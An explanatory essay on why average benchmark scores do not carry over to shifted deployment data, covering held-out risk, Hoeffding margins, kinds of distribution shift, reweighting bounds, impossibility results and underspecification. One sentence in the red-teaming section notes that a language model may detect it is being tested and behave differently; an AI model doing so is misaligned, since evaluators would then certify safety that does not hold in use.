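# Why average benchmark scores do not guarantee AI performance outside the training distribution

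## What a benchmark average measures

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The fitted program, or model, takes an input, such as a brain scan, a loan application or a question in English, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis, a probability of default or an answer. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. The main result is nearly always an average, such as the percentage of cases a model gets right. Scoring a model by its average over a fixed set of cases is called average-case evaluation.

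A hospital or bank choosing an AI system may have little to go on besides its average benchmark score. But a model that scores 95% on its benchmark can do far worse at another hospital or with next year's borrowers. Whether that drop is surprising depends on what the 95% was an estimate of.

### The held-out test

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 past scans, each with a confirmed diagnosis, and wants a model that reads new ones. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Developers split the data into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs best match the diagnoses in the training set. Developers use the validation set to detect when the model starts to fit the peculiarities of the training cases. They use the test set only after training is over, and the model's score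 on it is the held-out test result. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains why separate data is necessary: a program can reach perfect accuracy on its training cases by memorizing them and still only be able to guess on new ones.

The 50,000 scans come from a larger population, which consists of all the scans that this hospital's patients, machines and referral habits could have produced, with each kind of scan occurring at its own frequency. This population, including those frequencies, is the training distribution. The deployment distribution is the population of cases on which the model is used, and any difference between the two is distribution shift. A case from the training distribution is in-distribution, and a case from a different distribution is out-of-distribution.

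The quantity that a held-out test estimates is called risk. To define it, one first chooses a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that grades each answer. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model f is its expected loss over a population P:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], where X is a random input from P and Y its true outcome.

With the simple loss, risk is the error rate over the whole population, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Nobody can observe the risk directly, since that would take every case the population might yield. The test average estimates it from n cases, much as an opinion poll estimates a population's views from a sample. If the cases are a random sample from P, each has expected loss R(f), and so does their average. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020)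 describes a good held-out result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract does not cover performance on any particular group of cases or on any other distribution. One training procedure can yield many models that meet it equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

### How close the estimate is

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the margin of error for any population and any loss between 0 and 1. For n independent test cases, the probability that the measured risk misses the true risk by t or more is at most

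2 × exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 test cases, t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a model gets 90% of such a test right, the interval for its true accuracy is 88.6% to 91.4%. Intervals computed this way contain the true accuracy for at least 95% of the test sets one might collect. The margin is 4.3 points with 1,000 cases and 0.14 points with a million, because it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

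Ten thousand is a common size for benchmark test sets, and *Dive into Deep Learning* reaches the same number by a rougher calculation. The standard deviation of a measured error rate is at most √(0.25/n), which is half a point at that size, so two standard deviations make one point. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds at every sample size and not just in the limit, but it can be wider than necessary. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, objects that a bare accuracy figure doesn't separate the observed value from its uncertainty, and proposes reporting one of a family of upper bounds on risk instead. Some of these bounds use the variance of the losses. For a model that errs on 5% of 10,000 cases, a variance-based bound shrinks the one-sided margin from 1.2 points to about half a point.

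The interval depends on two conditions that evaluators often fail to meet. First, the test cases must be independent. A burst of twenty photographs of one fox is closer to one case than to twenty. Second, the model must be fixed before anyone looks at its test score. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) quotes a 1973 warning that if researchers reuse a test set and keep the model with the smallest error on it, that error will understate the true one, "sometimes substantially". If each of 20 models has an independent 5% chance of a misleading score, the probability that at least one score is misleading is 64%.

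Suppose both conditions hold. A million test scans from the same hospital would then fix the model's accuracy there to within a seventh of a percentage point, but would give no information about the hospital across town, because Hoeffding's formula depends on the sample size n and not on the deployment distribution. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) observes that when developers split one dataset at random, any artefact in the data can end up in both halves, and a model that relies on it will pass. Proving anything about a model once the data have changed requires further assumptions about the change.

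### The same model at 95% and at 60%

Take a test of 1,000 cases on which a model gets 950 right. All 50 errors fall in one group, and that group makes up 5% of the test. The model is thus wrong about everyone in the group and right about everyone else. Overall accuracy is the accuracy in each group weighted by the group's share:

0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%.

Now the model goes into use somewhere the group makes up 40% of cases:

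0.60 × 100% + 0.40 × 0% = 60%.

The model has not changed and would still give the same answers to all 1,000 test cases. The Hoeffding interval around the test score, from 90.7% to 99.3%, was valid for the population the test cases were drawn from. The average falls less when the accuracy gap is smaller. With 70% accuracy in the group and about 96% outside it, the average is again 95% on the test and falls to 86% in use.

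A second model might be correct on 94% of cases both inside and outside the group. It would rank below the first model on the benchmark, but in use it would score 94%, compared with the first model's 60%.

An evaluator could have predicted this by breaking the score down by group. Worst-case evaluation always does this, scoring a model on the group or shift where it performs worst within a stated range. Here that score is 0% for the first model and 94% for the second. However, fifty cases are enough to estimate accuracy only to within 19 points, so the test reveals little about groups that are rare in it. Someone also has to think of the group beforehand.

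### Three kinds of shift

Only the mix of cases changed in that example, but other things can change too. The standard classification sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y stays the same.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age and diabetes, and moves from a general practice to a diabetes clinic. Far more of the clinic's patients have diabetes, but a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk in both places. A lender would face covariate shift if it started advertising to students and they defaulted as often as other applicants with the same finances. A wildlife survey would face it if it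 moved its cameras from grassland to forest.

Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, strokes are more common among patients at a specialist stroke centre than at an ordinary hospital, but they look the same on a scan. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) notes that the frequencies of repayment and default in banking can drift over the years. This is label shift as long as the applications of people who later default still look the same. Similarly, if deer multiply after a hunting ban, a camera will record more deer, but they will look the same in the photos as before.

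The third kind, concept shift, changes the relation between inputs and outcomes. Castro and colleagues give the example of two health centres in one international project that may grade the same image differently. They see no clear remedy other than making assumptions about the change or laboriously relabelling the data. When a lender starts to count a loan as in default after 60 days of arrears instead of 90, the right answer changes for some borrowers even though the borrowers haven't changed. Similarly, when taxonomists split one species into two, they change the right answers for a wildlife model.

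Real changes seldom involve only one kind of shift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of concept shift for models that forecast hospital occupancy. But it describes severely ill people coming in while people with milder illness stayed away, which is at least partly a change in the mix of inputs. When the input fully determines the label, as with a sharp photograph of a deer, the same change can be both covariate shift and label shift, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out. The classification is most useful for working out which measure of performance a given change will affect.

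### Ranking and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right. Many models in medicine and lending output a probability instead, and evaluators judge that probability in two separate ways.

A benchmark can measure whether a model ranks cases correctly. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A benchmark can also measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, one in ten has the disease.

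A model's calibration can worsen while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose a lender's model sorts 1,000 applicants into a high-risk and a low-risk bin. The high-risk bin contains 60 of the 100 applicants who will default and 180 of the 900 who will repay. A quarter of the people in that bin default, and the model correctly assigns each of them a probability of 25%. If defaults double to 200 in 1,000, but defaulters and repayers otherwise look the same as before, the high-risk bin contains 120 defaulters and 160 repayers. Now 43% of the people in it default, but the model still assigns them a probability of 25%. The AUROC is 0.70 in both cases (counting ties as half), because it compares a random defaulter with a random repayer, regardless of how many there are of each.

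Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found this pattern in records from LendingClub, an American online lender. They trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The AUROC was mediocre but steady, between 0.61 and 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans and between 0.62 and 0.66 on 2016 loans. But the default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities for 2016 were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Adding a single constant to all of a model's predicted log-odds removed between 64% and 93% of that error. However, the researchers chose the constant using the 2016 default rate, which no lender knows when it makes the loans. It is unclear why the rate rose. The public data contain only loans that had already reached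 an outcome, so the 2016 rate may partly reflect which loans had finished by then.

Covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes, can lower a model's AUROC without harming its calibration. Van Amsterdam proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under such a shift, provided the new inputs are all of kinds that occurred in the training distribution. But the AUROC falls at a clinic where every patient has roughly the same risk, because there is little difference to rank them by, even though each prediction is as good as before.

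Since diagnosis usually infers a disease from its effects, and prognosis an outcome from its causes, van Amsterdam expects AUROC to change less at new sites for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones. Data from a review of cardiovascular models support this. External validation tests a model on data from an institution, place or period that did not supply its training data. The relative change in AUROC between the original study and external validation had about eight times the variance for prognostic models that it had for diagnostic ones. However, only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the review had no figures on calibration, so the theory's predictions about calibration went untested. The theory also implies, contrary to the usual reading of validation studies, that if AUROC and calibration both hold steady at a new site, the site probably differs little from the original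 one.

### The training distribution of a language model

An evaluator of a hospital model can list the hospitals, years and scanners that supplied its data, and check whether a new case comes from somewhere else. This check is not possible for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their developers train them on vast collections of text from many sources, then adjust them using selected examples and ratings of their answers, and outsiders mostly do not know what these data contain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much the developers of such models disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque.

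California and the European Union now require summaries of what training data contain. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that such summaries leave out the practices and reasoning by which companies build their datasets. Even with a complete inventory, it would be hard to say which population of questions the data represent, because web pages, books and computer code are not a sample of the questions people will later ask a chatbot. More basically, evaluators can rarely tell from a summary whether a "held-out" benchmark question is new to the model or appears word for word in the training data, together with its answer.

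## What a test score can guarantee when the data change

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the population the test cases came from. The simplest way to apply a test result to another population is to weight each kind of case by how much more or less often it occurs there.

### Reweighting the test cases

Let P be the distribution behind the test cases and Q the deployment distribution. Write p(x, y) and q(x, y) for how often a case with input x and outcome y occurs in each. The deployment risk is the sum of the losses over all possible cases, each multiplied by its deployment frequency:

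R_Q(f) = Σ q(x, y) × loss(f(x), y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x, y) gives

R_Q(f) = Σ p(x, y) × w(x, y) × loss(f(x), y) = E_P[w(X, Y) × loss(f(X), Y)],

where w = q/p is the density ratio. A case with w = 8 is eight times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployment risk is therefore an average over the test distribution, with each loss multiplied by its density ratio. (With continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.)

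The ratio simplifies to w = q(x)/p(x) under covariate shift and to w = q(y)/p(y) under label shift, because the unchanged part cancels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses both versions to estimate a model's accuracy without deployment labels.

The model in the earlier example got 950 of 1,000 test cases right, and all 50 errors were in a group whose share then grew from 5% to 40%. If the cases inside and outside the group otherwise look as they did before, w is 0.40/0.05 = 8 in the group and 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 outside it. Each of the 50 errors now counts eight times, so the model's reweighted error is 50 × 8 / 1,000 = 40%. The second model made 3 errors in the group and 57 outside it, so its reweighted error is (3 × 8 + 57 × 0.63) / 1,000 = 6%. Both figures match the models' actual error rates in deployment.

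An evaluator who doesn't know w for every case may still be able to put a ceiling on it. If w never exceeds B, then

R_Q(f) ≤ B × R_P(f),

because replacing every w with B can only raise the average. In the example B = 8, so a model with 5% test error has at most 40% deployment error, whichever cases it gets wrong. The first model reaches that limit exactly, which means that no tighter bound can follow from B and the test error alone. For the second model the limit is 48%, although its actual error is 6%. The bound always ranks models in the same order as the test does, and here that order is wrong. It also becomes empty once the test error reaches 12.5%, since eight times that is 100%.

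Reweighting also magnifies sampling error. The weighted losses range from 0 to 8 instead of 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's margin is eight times as wide, or 34 points with 1,000 test cases. Reducing it to 4.3 points again would require 64,000 test cases. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes less pessimistic bounds that use the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the density ratio instead of taking its maximum.

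### Cases the test could not contain

The derivation divides by p, so it fails for any case that has zero frequency in the test distribution. Suppose that a tenth of a new hospital's scans are of infants, and the test hospital treats only adults. For infants w is infinite, and no B exists. What remains is

deployment error = 0.9 × error on adults + 0.1 × error on infants.

If the adults resemble those in the test and the model errs on 5% of them, its total error rate is between 4.5% and 14.5%. A million more adult scans would not narrow that range. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an error bound with a term for this missing overlap between the test data and the new data.

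It is easy to notice when a dataset has no infants, but overlap is harder to define for photographs or text because the same input almost never occurs twice. In practice, evaluators compare coarser features, such as age and scanner model, and assume that the remaining differences don't affect the error.

### A bound from unlabelled inputs

A deploying hospital often has plenty of its own scans but no confirmed diagnoses for them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known bound for this situation. It applies to yes-or-no predictions and to a hypothesis class H, the set of models that a training procedure could return. For every model h in H,

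error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

The first term is the error on the source distribution P, which a held-out test estimates.

The second term, ½d, measures the distance between the two input distributions. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on inputs from P and how often they disagree on inputs from Q. Measuring this requires no labels, because whether two models disagree doesn't depend on which is right. Ben-David and colleagues estimate such distances by training a classifier to tell source inputs from deployment inputs. If it does no better than chance, the estimate is zero. If it gets 60% right on equal numbers of each, the estimate is 2 × 0.60 − 1, or 20 points. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, so practitioners use the best one they can train, which may miss a difference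 and make the distance look too small.

The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and deployment error that any single model in H achieves. The best joint model, h*, is the model that achieves it.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. Wherever h is wrong in deployment, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the deployment error of h is at most that of h* plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most ½d higher in deployment than at the source. At the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most error_P(h) + error_P(h*).

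In the running example, only the group's share changes, and it changes by 35 percentage points, so no set of inputs can change in frequency by more than that. The bound is then at most 5% + 35% + λ. If some model in H makes no errors on either distribution, λ is zero and the bound is 40%, the same as before.

Estimating the distance from samples adds another term to the bound. This term depends on the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that the models in H can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each place, the term is 57 percentage points at 95% confidence. With a million inputs from each, it is 7 points. The VC dimension of a large neural network can be in the millions, which puts the bound above 100% error for any realistic sample size. For such models, the bound shows what deployment error depends on but gives no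 useful limit on it.

More unlabelled data would shrink the sampling term, but it would not help with λ, which includes the deployment error of h* and so can't be measured without deployment outcomes. The lender that tightened its definition of default has the same applicants as before, so ½d is zero. But if the new definition changes the right answer for 10% of them, every model is wrong about each of those borrowers under one definition or the other, so λ is at least 10%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that closing the distance between inputs may not be enough. This lender knows that its definition changed, but if a recession changed which borrowers default, neither the old loan records nor the new applications would reveal it.

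### Two worlds with the same data

No method can make up for the missing labels without an assumption about how the data have shifted. Suppose a hospital has unlimited labelled scans from the hospital where the model was tested, and unlimited unlabelled scans of its own. A faint ring appears on 40% of its own scans but never on those from the test hospital. The model classifies all the patients whose scans show the ring as healthy, and it is wrong on 5% of the hospital's other scans.

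In world A, the ring is a harmless artefact of a new scanner, and all the patients whose scans show it are healthy. The model's error is 0.6 × 5% = 3%. In world B, the ring is a sign of disease, and all those patients are ill. The model's error is then 3% + 40% = 43%.

The labelled scans from the test hospital are the same in both worlds, and so are the hospital's own unlabelled scans. Any estimation method takes these data as input, so it returns the same number in both. Since the true errors are 40 points apart, that number is at least 20 points off in one of the worlds. Random choices inside the method don't help, because the estimates then have the same distribution in both worlds. More scans wouldn't help either because, as Mukundan and colleagues argue for inference in general, more observations of the same kind cannot distinguish two accounts that make the same predictions about all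 of them.

Garg and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an evaluator knows the source distribution and the deployment inputs perfectly. The evaluator can then determine an arbitrary model's accuracy in deployment if and only if the data and assumptions leave only one possible relation between deployment inputs and outcomes. If they leave two, one can construct a model whose error differs between them. This model predicts negative wherever a positive outcome is more likely under the first relation than under the second, and positive elsewhere, so its error is higher under the first relation.

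The argument also holds for familiar inputs. The lender in the calibration example had 240 of every 1,000 applicants in its high-risk bin. If that number rises to 280, the cause could be covariate shift, where riskier people are applying but people in each bin default as often as before. In that case, 25% of the high-risk bin and 10.8% of all applicants will default. The cause could equally be label shift, as in the earlier example where defaults doubled. In that case, 43% of the high-risk bin and 20% of all applicants will default. The lender can't tell from the count of 280 alone which shift has occurred.

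Garg and colleagues make this point with two overlapping bell curves, and conclude that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under both kinds of shift. (They state that the two possible errors differ for every classifier. A sign error in their derivation hides some exceptions, such as a cut-off halfway between two equally common classes, but one classifier with two possible errors is enough for the conclusion.)

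A related result concerns training a model rather than testing one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) place the source inputs on the odd-numbered points of a fine grid and the deployment inputs on the even-numbered points. Simple threshold models can hardly distinguish the two sets, so the distance between them is close to zero. The relation between inputs and outcomes also counts as unchanged, but only because no input occurs in both sets. The even points could all have the label 1, or they could all have the label 0. Whatever model an algorithm produces, its error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

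They prove that an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes does not guarantee successful learning if only the input distributions are close, or if only λ is small, meaning that some model does well on both distributions. Without further assumptions, a guarantee requires both a small distance and a small λ. For simplicity, the source and target inputs in their examples do not overlap, but giving every point a very small frequency in the source wouldn't change the outcome, because a realistic sample would still miss most of the points. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, the necessary sample grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

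Reweighting can do harm when its assumption is false. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives another pair of examples, which have the same training labels and the same deployment inputs. Those inputs all come from a small region at the edge of the training data. If the labels in that region are the same as in training, retraining on reweighted data brings the deployment error towards zero, while ordinary training gets everything there wrong. If the labels are the opposite, reweighting gets everything there wrong and ordinary training succeeds.

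*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-worlds argument to systems that return a set of plausible answers, which a technique called conformal prediction can calibrate. The set must include the right answer at a stated rate for every class, not just on average. A system can always meet this requirement by listing every class, but such a list is useless. Han, Qu and colleagues prove that if the shift is unrestricted, a method without deployment labels that meets the requirement in two indistinguishable worlds must return larger sets than necessary in one of them.

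### No failures in n trials

Sometimes the average error matters less than one rare and serious failure, such as a missed brain haemorrhage. A test may contain no such failure at all. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and p ≈ 3/n,

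because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the gallbladder and appendix. None of the series reported a major injury to a blood vessel that cost a patient a limb or their life. Depending on the series, the data were still compatible with a risk of up to 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

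An upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate requires about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. When there are no failures, the rule gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality. For 10,000 trials, the limit is 0.03%, compared with Hoeffding's one-sided margin of 1.2%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers from a language model. Limiting the harm rate to 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers, so AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts, is large enough. It provides much weaker evidence about rarer harms. If none of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 are multiplied by only 0.77. Kaur adds that the prompts must represent those in deployment, and that passing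 must reflect more than success on those particular prompts. The second condition can fail if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

The trials therefore have to come from the deployment distribution. If they come from another distribution and w can be as high as 8, then 30,000 clean trials support a limit on the deployment failure rate of only 8 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,250. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 240,000 clean trials. If some deployment cases could never occur in the test, no number of clean trials is enough. The trials must also be independent, so 30,000 rewordings of 100 prompts would not count as 30,000 trials.

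### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The obvious objection is that these proofs assume the worst case, in which the deployment labels are set to defeat the model. Real hospitals differ in more ordinary ways, such as having older patients or another brand of scanner, and a tumour that looks malignant in one city seldom looks benign in another. Even *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* acknowledges that adaptation "works in practice". Models with higher test scores also often do better on shifted data.

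Garg and colleagues themselves offer some of the best evidence for the objection. They prove that no method can always work, but they also propose one that often does. It sets a threshold on the model's confidence in its answers so that, on held-out source data, the share of cases below the threshold equals the model's error rate. The estimated deployment error is then the share of unlabelled deployment cases below the same threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues also prove that it works in a simple model of shift involving a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The only change in this model is how often the shortcut agrees with the right answer.

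The objection is correct that the worst case is a poor forecast of the typical case. But a guarantee requires an assumption about the structure of real shifts, and there must be grounds for believing that assumption. The loan example needed no adversary, only two ordinary kinds of shift that the lender could not tell apart, and the threshold method would have given the same error estimate for both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says the purpose of out-of-distribution theory is to make such assumptions explicit, without promising extrapolation to arbitrary distributions.

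| Assumption | Guarantee | Can an evaluator check it without deployment labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: every kind of deployment case can occur in the test | Density ratios are finite, but this alone gives no limit on the error | Partly, by comparing inputs; small gaps can escape notice |
| Unchanged input-outcome relation, plus overlap | Reweighting by q(x)/p(x) gives the deployment error | No |
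| Unchanged inputs for each outcome, with outcomes that leave distinct traces in the inputs | Reweighting by q(y)/p(y) gives the deployment error | Partly; the inputs can refute it but not confirm it |
| Bounded shift: w is at most B for every input and outcome | Deployment error is at most B times test error | Only the part that concerns inputs |
| Small distance between inputs and small λ | Deployment error is at most test error + ½d + λ | The distance, yes; λ, no |

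Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, accept the first two assumptions and estimate the deployment error of any fixed model from source outcomes and unlabelled deployment cases. They also correct for outcomes that are missing because of earlier decisions. In experiments with intensive-care records, their estimates tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. They acknowledge that one cannot use the data to test directly whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same.

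Label shift is a little easier to check. Under label shift, the inputs for each outcome have the same distribution as before, so the new inputs must be some mixture of those old distributions. An evaluator can reject label shift if no mixture fits. A good fit proves little, though. For the lender with two bins, any moderate change in the size of the high-risk bin fits some default rate. The check also requires the inputs to differ between outcomes. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) gives the extreme case in which inputs and outcomes are unrelated, so a change in the outcome rate does not change the distribution of inputs at all.

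Even when the assumption holds, correcting for the shift can leave many requests unanswered. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports an experiment with a virtual assistant that could decline requests. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30%, the precision of the old policy fell to 75%. Reweighting with the exact frequencies restored precision to 94%, but the assistant then answered only 46% of requests. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed but the inputs did not, the density ratios of the inputs contained no information for correcting the shift.

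A bounded shift can include some change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because the ceiling B applies to both together. But the ceiling has to come from outside knowledge. A hospital might know from census data that no age group will be more than three times as common among its patients as in the test, but it cannot learn from unlabelled scans whether the same limit holds for every combination of scan and diagnosis. If the scan fully determines the diagnosis, changing the right answer for even one kind of scan makes w infinite. Restricting the shift to changes in the mix of groups avoids that problem. Worst-case subpopulation measures are based on this restriction, and score a model on the group where it performs worst, among groups above a minimum size.

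Deployment labels make most of these assumptions unnecessary. One confirmed diagnosis for a patient with the ring would distinguish world A from world B. A thousand labelled cases drawn at random from deployment are enough to estimate the model's overall accuracy to within 4.3 points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. A guarantee for every class requires enough labelled cases from each one. Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 57 per class to guarantee 90% coverage for each of ten classes at 95% overall confidence. If a class has fewer, the system must include it in every prediction set.

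Labels from this year's deployment are still a poor guide to next year's if conditions change again. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies a world that switches between calm and crisis. Future error differs from past error by the change in the share of crisis cases times the difference between the model's crisis error and its calm error. Two worlds with identical calm histories can have different futures, and no amount of calm data can distinguish them. Across 25 years of global stock indices, a penalty based on the share of crisis periods that actually followed had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the change in error, while an estimate from the training period alone had no significant correlation.

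## Models with equal test scores that behave differently

Many models can fit the same data equally well, and the data do not determine which one a training procedure returns. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They looked for it by repeatedly training the same models with only trivial changes.

### Forecasting from the first weeks of an epidemic

Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic in a population of N people, of whom S are still susceptible and I are infected. The model has two unknown numbers, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D. The number of infected people changes at the rate

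dI/dt = β × (S/N) × I − I/D.

In the first weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts are therefore enough to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately.

An infectious period of 10 days with β = 0.3 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does an infectious period of 2 days with β = 0.7. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R is the number of people one case infects at the start and equals β times the infectious period. The peak is 30% of the population with the 10-day period, where R is 3, but only 4.5% with the 2-day period, where R is 1.4.

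D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, which adjusts β and D in small steps from a starting guess. The starting value of D determined which pair of values gradient descent returned, and pairs that fitted the early data equally well could lead to peak forecasts orders of magnitude apart. The equations were correct, since they had also generated the data. Epidemiologists deal with the problem by adding outside information, such as how long patients carry a virus and how often people meet.

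### Fifty copies of one image classifier

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers. Training usually starts from random values and goes through the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed controls both. D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a model with different seeds and checked that their held-out scores were nearly equal. They then compared the copies on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to test one kind of change or requirement.

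One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet benchmark photographs. Another used 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on a separate collection of 300 million images. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with strong artificial corruptions and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

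| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their scores on pixelated images roughly followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which copies would do well on corrupted ones. For each type of corruption, the 95% interval for the correlation between the two included zero, though with 50 copies a true correlation of 0.2 could easily go unnoticed.

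Two ResNet-50 copies also gave different answers to 25% of ordinary images from the categories that ObjectNet covers, and to 51% of ObjectNet images. Part of that increase is expected, because the copies misclassify most ObjectNet images and can do so in many different ways. But their accuracies on ObjectNet also differed by more than random errors would produce, while their accuracies on ordinary images did not.

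### Cameras, skin types and genes

In one of the same study's smaller, medical experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUROC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Scores vary more by chance on a small test, and the new camera's test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference remained statistically significant in a test that accounted for this (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a clinic with that camera would get different risk estimates depending on which copy it received.

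The evidence is weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Ten copies had similar overall accuracy but varied more within some skin types, so some copies would look less fair than others. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels at random to see how much variation small groups would produce by chance. Chance could explain the results for three of the four skin types they tested. The exception, type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, had a p-value of 0.03, but four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call the result exploratory.

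Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks, for example in polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Neighbouring variants are often so strongly correlated that researchers keep just one from each cluster, and within the training population it hardly matters which. D'Amour and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants from the clusters. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants but varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135. Choosing the variants by a standard rule gave a slight advantage among British participants but none among the others.

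### Stereotypes and hospital routines

To learn how the copies differ in more than accuracy, D'Amour and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model. They pretrained it on general text five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times for each specific task, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All the models were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. The researchers then measured how closely each model's treatment of "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in the occupation mentioned. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy, so a model could score just as well while relying less on the stereotype. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so fine-tuning did not erase differences from pretraining.

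In another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the held-out score was partly informative. Its rank correlation with accuracy on sentences containing spelling errors was about 0.4, but for most of the other stress tests in that task the correlation was close to zero.

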